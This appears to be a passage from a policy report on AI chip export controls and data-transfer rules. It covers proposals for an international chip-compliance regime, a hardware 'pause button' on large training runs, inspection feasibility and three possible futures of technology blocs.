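None of these estimates isolates the cost of AI chip controls. The OECD/WTO model uses trade data from 2017, before chatbots and large AI clusters became common, so it may understate the value of data transfers to AI companies. The report cites a 2023 study by Ruiqi Sun and Daniel Trefler, which found that adopting AI increased a service's foreign users tenfold, but only about half as much in countries with strict limits on data transfers.

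### What the models leave out

Governments adopt many of these rules for security, but the OECD/WTO model assigns no value to security. It counts trade costs, customer trust and data management costs. If a rule stops a foreign intelligence service from buying data on soldiers' locations, the model includes the lost sale but leaves out the security benefit.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing benefit could matter. A security rule pays for itself if:

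Fall in the yearly chance of an attack × damage from the attack > yearly cost of the rule

Suppose a set of rules costs the world $1 trillion a year and guards against an attack that would do $20 trillion of damage. The rules would be worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of that attack by more than five percentage points. A rule that costs $10 billion a year would only need to cut it by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures for the probabilities, so this calculation cannot settle the argument, but it shows why a narrow rule is much easier to justify than a complete split.

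The formula also does not show who bears the costs. IFP treats a larger American lead in computing power as the main benefit of chip controls. That benefit goes to the United States and perhaps its allies, while a Malaysian data centre may bear part of the cost. Defenders of the controls can fairly say that GDP models do not measure the security the controls are meant to provide, but they have not published a comparable estimate of that security gain.

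### Proposals for a global chip regime

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear controls. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

The scheme would start with a registry of chips, add random audits, and later require security features in the chips. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Only a few producing countries would need to join the agreement, because all the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Because chips age quickly, stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long.

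Unlike current American controls, the agreement would give an excluded country a published way to qualify. Belfield accepts that critics could still object, as they do to the nuclear treaty, that it is unfair for a few countries to decide who may have a powerful technology.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a worldwide "pause button". Governments could limit chip production, and hardware could block any training run above an agreed number of operations. An expert panel would revise the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would mainly have to open their records and some data centres to inspection, but a pause button would also require them to accept chips that could stop working for a purpose their own government wanted.

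#### Whether rivals would accept inspection

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Allies' companies may object too. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

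The Cold War offers evidence for both views. The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that needed no access. In 1987, however, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to inspect each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Rivals can therefore accept inspection, but this agreement took decades to reach, and both countries were already willing to give up a specific weapon.

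The objection also depends on what inspectors would check. Counting chips reveals little about a company's work, and Belfield suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres. Finding out what the chips compute would be far more intrusive and less reliable. An agreement to limit the number of chips in each place would therefore be easier to accept and verify than one to ban particular kinds of training. But it would not stop a government from using its permitted chips for a secret military project.

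### Three possible futures

With two closed blocs, countries would have to choose between American and Chinese chips, cloud services and models, and data would rarely pass between the blocs. With overlapping clubs, a country could join one group for chips, another for privacy and a third for trade, even if rival countries led those groups. Under a thin global minimum, the United States and China would keep most of their restrictions but agree on a few rules that serve both.

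| Future | Sign in chip rules | Sign in data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two closed blocs | BIS refuses most licences for data centres with Chinese customers, and China forbids companies to comply | Governments require case-by-case approval for most transfers to the other bloc |
| Overlapping clubs | The United States publishes criteria that let trusted foreign data centres buy chips without separate licences | More countries accept each other's privacy laws or a common certificate |
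| Thin global minimum | The United States and China share evidence of chip theft or false customs declarations | World Trade Organization members add a basic clause on data transfers to their e-commerce agreement |

Published forecasts differ. Closed blocs are less likely if Natalucci and Rebucci are right, while Paterson's argument leaves little hope for even a modest global agreement. Weymouth expects "techno-blocs" to entrench the division unless international institutions gain power over the dominant companies. He also notes that a country can belong to several blocs at once, an arrangement closer to overlapping clubs than to a new Cold War. Belfield thinks a global regime could take years or decades to build.

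Singapore already takes part in overlapping international arrangements: it has signed the Pax Silica declaration, accepts Global CBPR certificates and belongs to a trade agreement with China. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. That advice would be harder to follow if countries split into closed blocs, because Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models.

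Chip and data rules may develop differently. A company can often meet several countries' privacy standards at once by adding safeguards, so overlapping groups of countries with shared data rules could work for a long time. A data centre that wants both American chips and large Chinese customers needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If BIS usually refuses, computing power could divide into blocs even while most personal data still crosses borders.
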